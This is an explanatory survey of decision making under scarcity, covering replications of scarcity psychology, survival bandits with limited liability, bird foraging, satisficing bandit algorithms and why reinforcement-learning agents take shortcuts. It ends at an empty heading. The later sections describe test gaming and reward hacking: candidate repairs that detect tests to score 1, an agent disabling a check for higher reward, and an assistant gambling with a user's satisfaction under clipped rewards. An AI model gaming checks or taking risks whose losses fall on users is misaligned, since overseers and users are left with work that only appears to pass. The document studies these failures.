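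Borrowing time is usually a mistake if each borrowed second takes two from a later round that is just as valuable. Suppose each of two rounds is worth 12√*t* points for *t* seconds of play, and a player has 9 seconds for each, for a total of 72 points. If she borrows 3 seconds for the first round and repays 6 from the second, her total falls to about 62. She might still borrow if she sees clearly how the extra seconds will help in the current round and hardly thinks about the next.

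The same paper reported that scarcity left people mentally tired. In a game based on *Wheel of Fortune*, players with few guesses scored lower on a cognitive test afterwards than players with many guesses, even though those with many had more to do (Wilson Quarterly, 2013). *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) then argued that poverty itself reduces mental capacity. In one of its studies, shoppers at a New Jersey mall thought about how they would deal with a car repair and took a test of reasoning with visual patterns (described in Collins, *Replicating scarcity*, 2022). Thinking about an expensive repair lowered the scores of poorer shoppers but not those of richer ones. In another study, Indian farmers did worse on cognitive tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it.

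The claim about tiredness has not held up. Camerer and colleagues repeated the *Wheel of Fortune* experiment in a 2018 project that retested social-science findings from *Nature* and *Science*. They found no significant effect even when they pooled all their participants, according to *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications. In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five of their own experiments with much larger samples, and the result on tiredness went in the opposite direction.

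The same replication supported the claims about focus and borrowing. Replication Index's *A Z-Curve Analysis of a Self-Replication* (2021) reports that 9 of the original paper's 13 significant results replicated, or 69%, compared with 37% in a well-known project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The comparison is a little generous to Shah and his co-authors, because they were repeating their own work, while other teams carried out most of the replications in that project. But they also reported that one of their main claims clearly failed to replicate, which makes their successes more credible.

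Other research on scarcity has fared worse. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 article, choosing ones they could run online and using 2.5 times the original number of participants in each. Only four gave significant results. Three of these had made people feel short of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. The fourth concerned economic insecurity and physical pain. In most of the 20 studies the effect was smaller than in the original, and in six it was in the opposite direction.

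"Four out of 20" slightly overstates the failure. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review and an assessment* (2022), the team withdrew one failed replication because its materials differed from the original's, and acknowledged that two of the original studies had reported no effect. Without these three, four out of 17 replicated. The original scarcity researchers replied in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They had also found errors in the analysis of two replications, but correcting these barely changed the estimates.

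Many of these 20 studies only asked people to imagine or remember having too little. A player who really has few guesses left, or a family that can't pay its rent, may respond differently, so the failed replications are stronger evidence against the effects of brief reminders of scarcity than against the effects of scarcity itself. O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledged that online experiments could not test the field research with farmers. Another review, *Poverty and economic decision making*, found that most of the evidence supported the link between poverty, narrow focus and borrowing, but methodological problems prevented a firm conclusion. The evidence it reviewed on reduced mental capacity was inconclusive, so Mani and colleagues' main claim remains unsettled.

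The review also found some support for the claim that poor people think more about trade-offs and so make more consistent choices as consumers, which seems to contradict the claim about neglect. The evidence here is also mixed, with FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value* listing one failed and one successful replication of a leading paper on the subject. Both claims could be true if people short of money compare today's purchases carefully but give too little weight to next month's bills.

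## Risk taking when the budget is nearly gone

Each trade adds to a trader's capital or takes from it, whereas the consultant had a fixed ten hours to divide. When the capital is gone, the trader has to stop. An agent in his position can become very cautious or very reckless, even if it maximizes only its expected total reward.

### A budget that can end the task

The standard model of repeated choice between uncertain rewards is the multi-armed bandit. At each step the agent picks one of several actions, which gives a random reward. In a survival bandit, the rewards also go into a budget, and the agent must stop when the budget runs out. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama formalised this version in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), the agent must learn what rewards the actions give and also has an explicit aversion to ruin, whose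 strength the designer sets.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, left out both the learning and the aversion. Their agent knows the odds and has no attitude to risk. If its budget is *b* and an action brings a reward of *R*, the new budget is

*b* + max(−*b*, *R*),

and the task ends if this is zero. The agent can never lose more than it has, so its reward is clipped at the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10.

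With budget *b* at step *t*, the agent can expect to earn

*v*ₜ(*b*) = E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + Σ *P*(*b*′|*b*)*v*ₜ₊₁(*b*′), over all *b*′ above 0,

where *b*′ is the budget after the next action. The first term is the clipped reward from that action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call its effect limited liability, after the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's remaining debts. It favours gambles, because the worst part of a large loss doesn't count. The second term is what the agent can expect to earn afterwards. It favours safety, because an agent that has run out of budget earns nothing more.

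### An assistant with one answer left

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant is helping someone with a complex problem, and its budget is her accumulated satisfaction. She ends the conversation if this runs out. An answer that satisfies her adds 10 and a neutral one adds 1, while one that leaves her dissatisfied subtracts 20 and one that leaves her very dissatisfied subtracts 100. The assistant can do three things:

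| Action | Possible results | Value with no limit | Value with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme, very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant loses only 10 from either bad result. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the extreme one 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. The assistant therefore switches to the extreme answer, which has the worst possible outcome of the three.

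The woman it is helping would not choose the extreme answer, because she bears the whole loss. That answer carries a 5% chance of a further 90 points of harm that the assistant doesn't count, or 4.5 on average. For the moderate answer, the uncounted harm is a 10% chance of 10 points, or 1 on average. Subtracting these averages again gives 4.5 for the extreme answer and 7 for the moderate one, so she is better off with the moderate answer. A company that lets an AI agent invest its money has the same problem, because the agent stops collecting rewards at bankruptcy but somebody may still have to pay the debts.

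In the last round, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50, so the budget doesn't have to be tiny for this to happen. Once the budget is above 20, the moderate answer is worth its full 7, while the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05*b* until the budget reaches 100. As the budget approaches zero, the bad results hardly count, and the three values approach 1, 9 and 9.5, the contributions of the good results alone. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that in the last round, an agent with a small enough budget always ranks its actions by the contributions of their good results alone.

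### Why more rounds bring caution

When many rounds remain, running out of budget also means losing whatever the agent would have earned in them. If the future is worth about the same after either of two actions, provided that the agent survives, the safer action is better when

(increase in the chance of surviving) × (value of the future) > (reward given up now).

With a budget of 10, asking for more detail gives up 8 points and removes a 5% chance that the conversation ends. By this rule, asking is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 160 points.

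The assistant needs a longer future than that, because a successful extreme answer also raises its budget to 20. Reaching 20 safely would take ten requests for detail, nine more rounds than the extreme answer, and each of those extra rounds would be worth about 7 points if used for a moderate answer. With those points included, the future has to be worth nearly 1,200 points, which takes roughly 170 rounds. This agrees with the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, in which the assistant stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds.

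Their general theorem allows for such differences in future value. The agent takes the safest action if the increase in its chance of surviving the next step is at least

(reward given up + best future value − worst future value) / best future value.

The best future value grows with the number of rounds left, but the gap between the best and worst may not grow as fast. With enough rounds left, even a small increase in safety can determine which action is best. Both effects disappear when the budget is so large that the agent would have something left even after the worst loss in every remaining round. The agent then takes the action with the highest average reward.

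An agent whose budget stays low can therefore be timid early in a long task and reckless at the end. The house seller also lowered her threshold as her last offer approached, but she was only becoming less demanding.

### Why a larger penalty does not help

A designer who sees the assistant gamble might raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000. This wouldn't change the assistant's choice, because with a budget of 10 it still counts the loss as 10.

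Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative instead. Only a request for detail leads to a neutral result, so if the designer raises the reward for that result from 1 to above 9, the assistant will ask for detail. The researchers prove that a large enough bonus always works if some action shares no possible results with the one to be avoided. But the person then gets an action worth 1 to her when she could have had one worth 7. A bonus for satisfying her would not bring back the moderate answer, since the extreme answer satisfies her more often.

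They also go too far in concluding that if the assistant could not ask for detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the extreme answer at low budgets. With a budget of 10 and one round left, any reward above 0 for leaving her *dissatisfied* would make the moderate answer worth more than 9, though no sensible designer would want to reward an assistant for that.

Their other remedy applies when a person cares about a longer future than the agent does. The designer can extend the agent's horizon until the agent prefers the safer action. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's present position divided by the difference in survival chances between the two actions. When that difference is only 5 percentage points, as in the example, the number of extra rounds can be very large, and planning further ahead takes more computation.

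Both remedies leave the clipping in place, which is a separate assumption from the forced ending and the only cause of the gamble in the last round. If the designer can count the final loss in full, the values return to 1, 7 and 4.5, and a larger penalty works again. The designer has to see the loss in time to do this, because debts discovered a year after the agent's task ended don't affect its reward.

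A proof and an approximate calculation support the two remedies, but the evidence includes no test on a trained agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated the best policies for three problems, including the assistant's and one with ten randomly generated actions. In both of these problems, agents with small budgets gained from limited liability when few rounds remained. When many rounds remained, they earned less than they could have without the survival constraint, because they had to play safe. With large budgets, the difference was close to zero.

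### Two coins and five language models

The third problem is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden one wins or loses $10 with equal chance. A player starts with $1 and must stop when her money is gone. In a three-round game, gold is the better start even though it pays nothing on average. If she plays the other rounds as well as possible, she ends with an average of $6.88 after starting with gold and $6.50 after starting with silver. In a ten-round game, silver is the better start, averaging $11 compared with $10 for gold.

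Jarne Ornia and colleagues described the game to five language models, all since superseded, and asked which coin they would pick first. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When allowed to compute for as long as they needed, all five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. When the researchers told the reasoning models to answer quickly and intuitively, they chose silver in the three-round game too.

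The researchers suggest that a model needs some reasoning to see the advantage of limited liability, so one with little room to reason will look cautious. If so, a shortage of money and a shortage of reasoning have opposite effects on risk taking in this game. But they presented the test as an illustration, not a measurement, and some of the written reasoning doesn't support their explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro capped the losses correctly in the three-round game but counted them in full in the last round of the ten-round game, so it reached the correct choice there through a faulty calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold and cited "careful calculation", but it showed none and described a loss as leaving it with −$9. An instruction to be intuitive may also do more than shorten the reasoning.

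### Hungry birds

Biologists studied a similar choice decades earlier. A small bird in winter can't feed at night, so it must store enough energy by dusk to last until morning. Suppose it can feed in two places that yield the same amount on average, one steadily and the other erratically. According to the energy-budget rule, which Stephens derived in 1981, it should choose the erratic place if

*x*₀ + *g*τ < *x*ₛ,

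where *x*₀ is its energy reserve, *g* the average gain per hour, τ the number of hours left and *x*ₛ the reserve it needs at dusk. Otherwise it should choose the steady one.

Suppose the bird needs 100 units at dusk and will have 90 on average. If its gains are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 at the steady place and 20 at the erratic one, its chance of surviving the night is 2% at the steady place and 31% at the erratic one. If it will have 110 on average, the chances are 98% and 69%, so the steady place is better.

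Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos*, tested this in aviaries with four juncos, which are small North American songbirds. The birds chose between two dishes. For example, one always held 3 millet seeds, while the other held 0 or 6 with equal chance. After 24 trials to learn what the dishes offered, each bird made 25 choices. Caraco controlled the birds' energy budgets by varying how long they went without food beforehand and how fast he fed them. When they could expect more food than they needed for the day, they significantly preferred the constant dish in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable one in two. When they could expect too little, they preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20. When supply roughly matched need, they most often showed no preference.

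The switch was striking, but each budget was tested on only three birds, and no bird had the low budget first. The gamble also could not have met the birds' needs. After the hungry period, birds on the low budget could expect about 270 seeds for the rest of the day and needed about 600 to maintain their weight. The variable dish gave at most double the average, so even a bird that won every time would have had only 540. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revision of the rule by Lim and colleagues in which animals with very low budgets become indifferent to risk again, as one would expect when even winning wouldn't meet their needs. Caraco's birds kept gambling, and may have been following a tendency that helps in an ordinary winter without calculating the odds in the aviary. Caraco reported a reviewer's warning that birds in a permanently poor environment might respond differently,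 and noted that they could do better by using less energy.

Later results are much less consistent. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when experimenters changed the animals' energy budget. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, hungry or thirsty mice became more averse to risk, whereas well-fed ones were indifferent. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risk when food was plentiful and became indifferent when it was scarce. This shift was in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer risk.

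In some of these failures, the experimenters may have made the wrong prediction. Houston and Rosenström point out that gambling is not always the best policy when reserves are low, and that an animal may respond as if it were in a natural environment that the experiment doesn't reproduce. For instance, an animal that must avoid starving over several days does better not to start the next day with very low reserves. Successive choices are a stricter test of the rule. Monkeys and people often return to a variable option after a win and leave it after a loss. Under the rule, an animal should never leave after a loss, since losing only puts it further from what it needs.

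### Whether the gambler is satisficing

A bird that needs a certain energy reserve by dusk has something like an aspiration level, and Houston and Rosenström cite psychologists who describe risk-sensitive behaviour as satisficing for that reason. Houston and Rosenström disagree, because most of the theory assumes that animals maximize their expected survival and reproduction. In the simplest model, any reserve above *x*ₛ is equally good at dusk, just as any acceptable offer is equally good to Simon's house seller. But the bird compares the two feeding places and picks the one with the better chance of reaching *x*ₛ, even when that chance is poor, instead of taking the first one that is good enough. It also can't lower its standard when nothing meets it, whereas Simon expected people to do so.

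The assistant calculates the value of all three actions and takes the highest, so it is optimizing and has no standard for what is good enough. But the limit has changed its objective from the full reward to the clipped one. With a budget of 60 and one round left, it would go back to the moderate answer without becoming more or less demanding.

A satisficer with the same clipped values and a standard of 7 could behave differently. If it considered the actions in the table's order, it would reject the request for detail and accept the moderate answer without considering the extreme one. It would accept the extreme answer if it considered that first.

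## Learning algorithms that aim for good enough

Reinforcement learning normally has no aspiration level. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses the standard definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. A policy with an expected total reward of 101 is therefore better than one with 100, even if the designer would have been happy with 80.

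A program trained this way can still learn to stop searching early. If every flat viewing subtracts 0.02 from its reward, the best policy is the flat buyer's, with a threshold of 0.8 that depends on the size of the penalty. A designer could also put a standard into the reward, giving 1 for any result above 80 and 0 for anything else. The program would then maximize its chance of passing 80, and would do any amount of unpenalised work to raise that chance from 98% to 99%. A designer who wants a program to stop searching once it finds something good enough has to build that into the learning algorithm.

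### Two hundred tries at a thousand options

Researchers have mostly studied such algorithms on multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to learn. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent gives up by not choosing the best option every time.

Russo and Van Roy (2018) use a simple case in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* to show why an agent may not have time to find the best option. Suppose there are 1,000 options, each with a fixed value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent has 200 tries. However it chooses, it has at most a one in five chance of trying the best option. But it needs only about ten tries on average to find an option worth at least 0.9, and the chance of finding none in 200 tries is less than one in a billion.

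If the agent tries new options until one meets a fixed standard and then keeps choosing that one, its average regret is:

| Standard | Regret over 200 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 44 |
| Never settles | 100 |

The best fixed standard is about 0.93, which performs barely better than 0.9. An agent that knows how the values are distributed can do a little better by lowering its standard from 0.93 at the start to 0.82 with 20 tries left, because a good option found later can be used for fewer tries.

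### Satisficing Thompson sampling

In most bandit problems the rewards are noisy, so trying an option once does not show what it is worth. Thompson sampling is a popular algorithm for this case. The agent keeps a probability distribution for the value of each option. At each step it draws one value per option from these distributions, chooses the option with the highest draw, and uses the reward to update the distributions.

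When there are many options, Thompson sampling rarely settles on a good one. Suppose the agent has found an option worth 0.95, and 980 untried options could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The agent will choose the good option again only if the values it draws for all 980 untried options fall below 0.95, which has a chance of less than one in 10²¹.

Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, introduced a version that can settle. As Russo and Van Roy describe it for a very large number of options, each round has four steps:

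1. For each option it has already tried, the agent draws a plausible value from its current beliefs.
2. It goes through these options in the order in which it tried them and stops at the first whose draw is within *D* of the best possible value.
3. It chooses that option, or an untried one if none qualifies.
4. It observes the reward and updates its beliefs.

The aspiration level is the best possible value minus *D*. If *D* is zero, the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling.

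Suppose rewards are 1 or 0, *D* is 0.1, and the agent has tried one option ten times and got nine rewards. If it began by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is a 30% chance that the option's true rate is at least 0.9. The agent therefore chooses it again 30% of the time and tries something new 70% of the time. If the option had given a reward only five times in ten, the agent would choose it again about three times in 10,000.

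Russo and Van Roy simulated problems with 250 options and a *D* of 0.05. With or without noise, regret per round in the early rounds fell much faster under satisficing Thompson sampling than under ordinary Thompson sampling. They also simulated 400 advertisements whose values depended partly on known features that many of the advertisements shared. Over 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round. A version that ignored the features earned 0.79, and ordinary Thompson sampling, which used the features but kept trying new advertisements, earned 0.67. These tests were short for the number of options. Given enough time, ordinary Thompson sampling finds the best option and keeps it, while the satisficing version may stay with one that is up to *D* worse.

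### What the regret bound guarantees

Russo and Van Roy give early rewards more weight by multiplying the regret in round *t* by α*ᵗ*, where α is slightly below 1. An α of 0.995 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 200 rounds, and 0.9999 to about 10,000. With infinitely many noiseless options, ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of 1/(2(1 − α)), while the satisficing version can keep its regret below 1/√(1 − α). For the shorter horizon, ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of 100, and the limit for the satisficing version is about 14. For the longer horizon, the figures are 5,000 and 100.

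Their general bound also covers noisy rewards:

regret ≤ *S*/(1 − α) + √(Γ*I*/(1 − α²)).

*S* is how much worse the satisfactory option is than the best one on average, so the first term is the loss from settling. The second term is an upper bound on the loss while the agent learns which option to settle for. *I* is the amount of information the agent needs to identify that option, and Γ reflects how much reward it gives up per unit of information.

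Settling for a good enough option helps because it reduces *I*, the information needed to identify the target option. Identifying the best of 1,000 equally promising options takes about 10 bits, and the best of a million takes about 20. Identifying the first option in the top tenth takes about 4.7 bits, however many options there are.

The guarantee is weak for short tasks. If one option in ten is satisfactory and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy's explicit formula limits the learning loss to about 214 when α is 0.995, but no agent could lose more than 200 anyway. The case for satisficing in 200 noisy tries therefore depends on the simulations. The formula is useful when α is 0.9999, because it limits the loss to about 1,900 out of a possible 10,000.

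Russo and Van Roy also prove that no algorithm can do much better than their bound in the hardest problems, where most options fall only slightly short of satisfactory. It takes many tries to distinguish these options from satisfactory ones. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their simulations suggest that regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, more slowly than the theorem implies, but they leave this unproved.

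The bound also averages over problems drawn from the agent's initial beliefs, which can be wrong. If the agent believes that some options are worth 1 when none is worth more than 0.6, then with a *D* of 0.1 it will keep trying new options indefinitely.

### A target that takes fewer bits to learn

The designer still has to choose *D*, and the first option within *D* of the best may not be the easiest good option to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent choose its own target, using rate-distortion theory. This is the branch of information theory that deals with the fewest bits needed to describe something if a certain average error is acceptable, as when a computer compresses a photograph. Here the agent describes its environment only as precisely as it needs to in order to act well. In each round it looks for the target that minimizes

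(bits needed to identify the target) + β × (average squared shortfall from the best option).

Suppose one of two options, A or B, is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Option C is always worth 0.9. An agent that aims for the best option has to learn one bit and has no shortfall, while an agent that aims for C has nothing to learn but falls short by 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared. The agent should therefore settle for C when β is below 100, and find out whether A or B is better when β is above 100.

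In larger problems the agent finds the target by repeated approximation. It draws a sample of environments that fit its beliefs, and in each one it starts with every option equally likely to be the target. It then repeatedly updates these probabilities with

*p*(*a*|*e*) ∝ *q*(*a*) exp(−β*d*(*a*, *e*)),

where *d*(*a*, *e*) is the squared shortfall of option *a* in environment *e*, and *q*(*a*) is the average probability of *a* across all the sampled environments. An option that is nearly the best in many environments gets a high *q* and can become the target in all of them, so the agent doesn't have to learn which environment it is in. Finally, the agent picks one of the environments at random, draws an option from its target probabilities and tries it. The update has the same form as Ortega and Braun's choice rule, but here the information has to come from the environment, and the agent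 calculates the starting probabilities *q* instead of bringing them as habits.

When β is close to zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large, it behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling. For a task of *T* rounds, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that if β = *T*/Γ,

regret ≤ 2√(Γ*TI*) + 2*T*ε.

Here *I* is the information needed to identify some target, and ε is that target's typical shortfall (the square root of its average squared shortfall). The bound holds for every target at once, so the designer benefits from the best one without having to specify it. The formula for β also implies that an agent with half as many rounds should put half as much weight on the shortfall, and so accept a cruder target.

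In simulations with up to 250 options, some values of β led to good-enough choices in fewer rounds than it took to find the best option. Some even led to the best option sooner than Thompson sampling did. This can happen because only the best option meets a target with a small tolerance when the second-best is far enough behind. But Arumugam and Van Roy found these values by trying many, which a designer with one short task can't do. On problems with 50 options, a version that adjusts β as it learns helped considerably when rewards were 1 or 0, but only marginally when they followed a normal distribution.

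Arumugam and colleagues describe an extension to tasks where actions have later consequences. An agent controlling a robot would need an enormous amount of information to learn exactly how the robot moves, so it learns a simplified model that gives actions nearly the same values. The researchers call this "rational satisficing" and contrast it with resource-rational analysis, which looks for the best policy within a limit. The two differ less than this suggests, because an agent that minimizes a weighted sum of bits and shortfall is also optimizing and, unlike satisficing Thompson sampling, has no aspiration level.

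### Keeping a running account for each option

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a much simpler method called risk-sensitive satisficing, for options that pay 1 or 0. The value of option *i* is

*RS*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ − *R*),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried the option, *E*ᵢ is its average reward so far, and *R* is the aspiration level. The agent always chooses the option with the highest value.

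Each success adds 1 − *R* to an option's value and each failure subtracts *R*, so the value of an option with a true success rate of *p* changes by *p* − *R* per try on average. If *p* is above *R*, the value tends to grow and the agent stays with that option. If *p* is below *R*, the value shrinks until another option has a higher value, which happens sooner for worse options.

Suppose option A has succeeded in 5 of 10 tries and option B in 2 of 3. If the standard *R* is 0.4, A has a value of 1.0 and B has 0.8, so the agent stays with the more familiar A although its average is lower. If *R* is 0.7, A has −2 and B has −0.1, so the agent chooses B. It would still choose B if B had succeeded only once, because B's value would then be −1.1. The agent therefore favors familiar options when something meets the standard and explores when nothing does.

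Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option has a success rate above *R*, the agent eventually chooses only such options. They also show that if *R* lies halfway between the best and second-best success rates, the regret of risk-sensitive satisficing never exceeds a fixed limit. By contrast, the regret of an algorithm that knows nothing about the success rates in advance grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. The limit is about 50 for two options with success rates of 0.51 and 0.49, and about 500 for rates of 0.501 and 0.499.

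When *R* is in that gap, only the best option is satisfactory, so satisficing and optimizing lead to the same choice. But setting *R* there requires knowing where the gap is, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi concede that having this information is a type of "cheating". With 100 options whose success rates are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess for *R* is 0.99, which falls between the top two rates only 37% of the time. The two researchers also note that their proof of the limit on regret uses approximations, although regret stayed below that limit in their simulations.

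In a test with 100 options, risk-sensitive satisficing with an ideal *R* had less regret than several other algorithms. One of them, UCB1-Tuned, had no information about the success rates, so that comparison is uneven. A fairer comparison is with an algorithm that received the same *R* but chose at random whenever no option's average met it. That algorithm did much worse, which suggests that the running account itself is useful.

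### When nothing meets the target

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, ask how a target can guide choice before anything has met it. If one divides every *RS* value by the total number of tries and adds *R*, the ranking of the options stays the same, and each value becomes

(1 − ρᵢ)*R* + ρᵢ*E*ᵢ,

where ρᵢ is the share of all tries that went to option *i*. This is a weighted average of the target and the evidence. The agent treats an option it has rarely tried as if it were about as good as the target, which is why it explores when its familiar options fall short.

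The agent also gives less weight to its evidence about an option when it tries other options. In one simulation, two options had success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and the target was 0.6. The agent alternated between them for 100 rounds and then chose freely. By round 100, the value of the poor option was about 0.4. After 1,000 rounds without another try, it would be about 0.58, although the agent had kept all its data. Shinriki and colleagues call this pseudo-forgetting. They predict that an animal's estimate of a food source it has abandoned will drift toward its current aspiration level, and suggest testing this by changing how much food the animal needs. They have not yet compared the model with animal behaviour.

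If no option can reach the target, the agent never settles on one. Every option's running score keeps dropping, and the agent ends up dividing its tries in inverse proportion to how far each option falls short. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and a target of 1, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5, so one try in six keeps going to the worse option. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations with eight options and a target of 1, regret grew linearly.

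Shinriki and colleagues reduced this regret by lowering the target as evidence accumulated that the other options were worse than the leader. Simon's chooser would lower the target until something met it, whereas this rule always keeps it slightly above the leader's average. The agent concentrates on the leader even though it falls short of the target, so the adjustment is closer to finding the best option than to settling for less. The rule worked in these simulations, but they have not proved that it is optimal.

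An unreachable target does less damage if the algorithm has a good fallback. SAT-UCB, a method by Michel and Ortner that Shinriki and colleagues describe, chooses among satisfactory options when there are any. Otherwise it switches to a standard optimizing algorithm, so an unreachable target, such as 1, turns it into an optimizer.

A target that is too low causes the opposite problem. With *R* = 0, risk-sensitive satisficing stays forever with the first option that pays. With *R* = 0.3 and success rates of 0.9 and 0.4, it may stay with the worse option and average 0.5 fewer successes per try. If 0.3 was enough for the designer, the agent has succeeded, and a measure that counts only shortfalls from the target would show no loss. But it is a failure if she chose 0.3 because she didn't know that 0.9 was possible, since an agent that settles on the worse option won't discover the better one.

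### Good enough on which measure

All of these results concern the reward that the algorithm receives, which may be a proxy. Suppose an agent can try 1,000 ways of repairing the online shop from the programmer's example, and its reward is a test score between 0 and 1. Of the hundred that score at least 0.9, ninety are genuine repairs that score between 0.9 and 0.99, and ten are special cases that detect the tests and score 1.

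An agent that tries the candidates in random order and keeps the first to score at least 0.9 has a 10% chance of choosing a special case. An optimizer with time to try them all will always choose one. Settling early therefore saves time and puts less optimization pressure on the test score. But if the designer raises the standard to 0.995, only special cases qualify, so the satisficer will always choose one too. Even at 0.9, it will usually choose one if special cases are easier to write and so come up first. Customers then still get wrong invoices, even though the search was short, the score met the standard and the regret is low.

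## How reinforcement learning arrives at shortcuts

The algorithms in the previous section stop when they meet a standard that someone built into them. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning have no such standard, but they also take shortcuts. Training can penalize delay, or the agent can fail to try the longer route. The agent can also learn to rely on the easiest cue in the data, or receive more reward for the shortcut than for the intended task. These problems need different remedies, and only some of the causes involve scarcity.

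### A price on time

Suppose an agent working on the online shop's invoices can make a proper repair in 20 steps, for a reward of 1, or take a shortcut that gets past the check in 5 steps, for 0.8. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting, so the routes are worth γ²⁰ and 0.8γ⁵:

| Discount factor | Proper repair | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

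The preference reverses at a discount factor of about 0.985, where 15 extra steps of waiting shrink a reward by exactly a fifth.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives three reasons for discounting future rewards: to express a preference for early rewards, to account for not knowing when the task will end, and to make learning more stable by giving less weight to distant rewards, which are hard to estimate. A designer who chooses a discount factor of 0.95 only for stability still gets an agent that behaves as if each step carried a 5% risk of the task ending with no further reward, so the agent hurries even when there is no deadline.

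Discounting favours the shortcut here because the shortcut earns the reward sooner. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if every episode has the same length and the reward comes only at the end, discounting does not change which policy is best. If the designer always paid the shop's agent at step 20, a discount factor of 0.95 would make the shortcut worth 0.29 and the repair 0.36. When episodes can end early, the designer can limit the distortion by keeping the discount factor close to 1. For a pass-or-fail reward and episodes of at most *H* steps, a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/*H*) keeps the discounted value within ξ of the true chance of passing. For *H* = 20 and ξ = 0.05, this minimum is about 0.997.

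Designers can also subtract a fixed penalty *c* for every step. The repair is then worth 1 − 20*c* and the shortcut 0.8 − 5*c*, so the agent prefers the shortcut if *c* is above about 0.013. Unlike a discount, a fixed penalty matters less when the rewards are larger. If both rewards were ten times as large, *c* would have to be ten times as large to change the agent's choice, but the discount factor at which its preference switches would stay the same.

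A penalty for each step can even reinforce failure. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small maps on which an agent moves from tile to tile. On one map, the agent has to reach a goal on an island, every step subtracts 1 point, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Counting step penalties alone, walking into the water after 5 steps loses 5 points and wandering for 50 steps loses 50, so training strengthened the mistake. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run, but not consistently across runs.

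Discounting can also affect how a language model reasons. When researchers lowered the discount factor on the reward for a correct answer in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the model branched off to new approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. They suggest that too few of the tokens before a correct answer earned credit, so training undervalued the intermediate steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 per token, for instance, a step 500 tokens before the answer gets less than 1% of the credit.

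A more patient agent doesn't always behave better, though. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch yields an immediate reward of 10 and another yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A less patient agent discounts the 50 too heavily to prefer that branch, and a more patient one gives too much weight to the loss that follows.

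Patience also makes elaborate shortcuts worthwhile. If disabling the shop's check took 30 steps and then earned a reward of 2, an agent would prefer that to the proper repair at any discount factor above about 0.93. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that makes the agent short-sighted as a safeguard, so that it has no incentive to set up a shortcut whose reward comes only many steps later. The agent may still stumble on such a shortcut if the set-up happens to be rewarded in the short run.

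### Routes that training never tries

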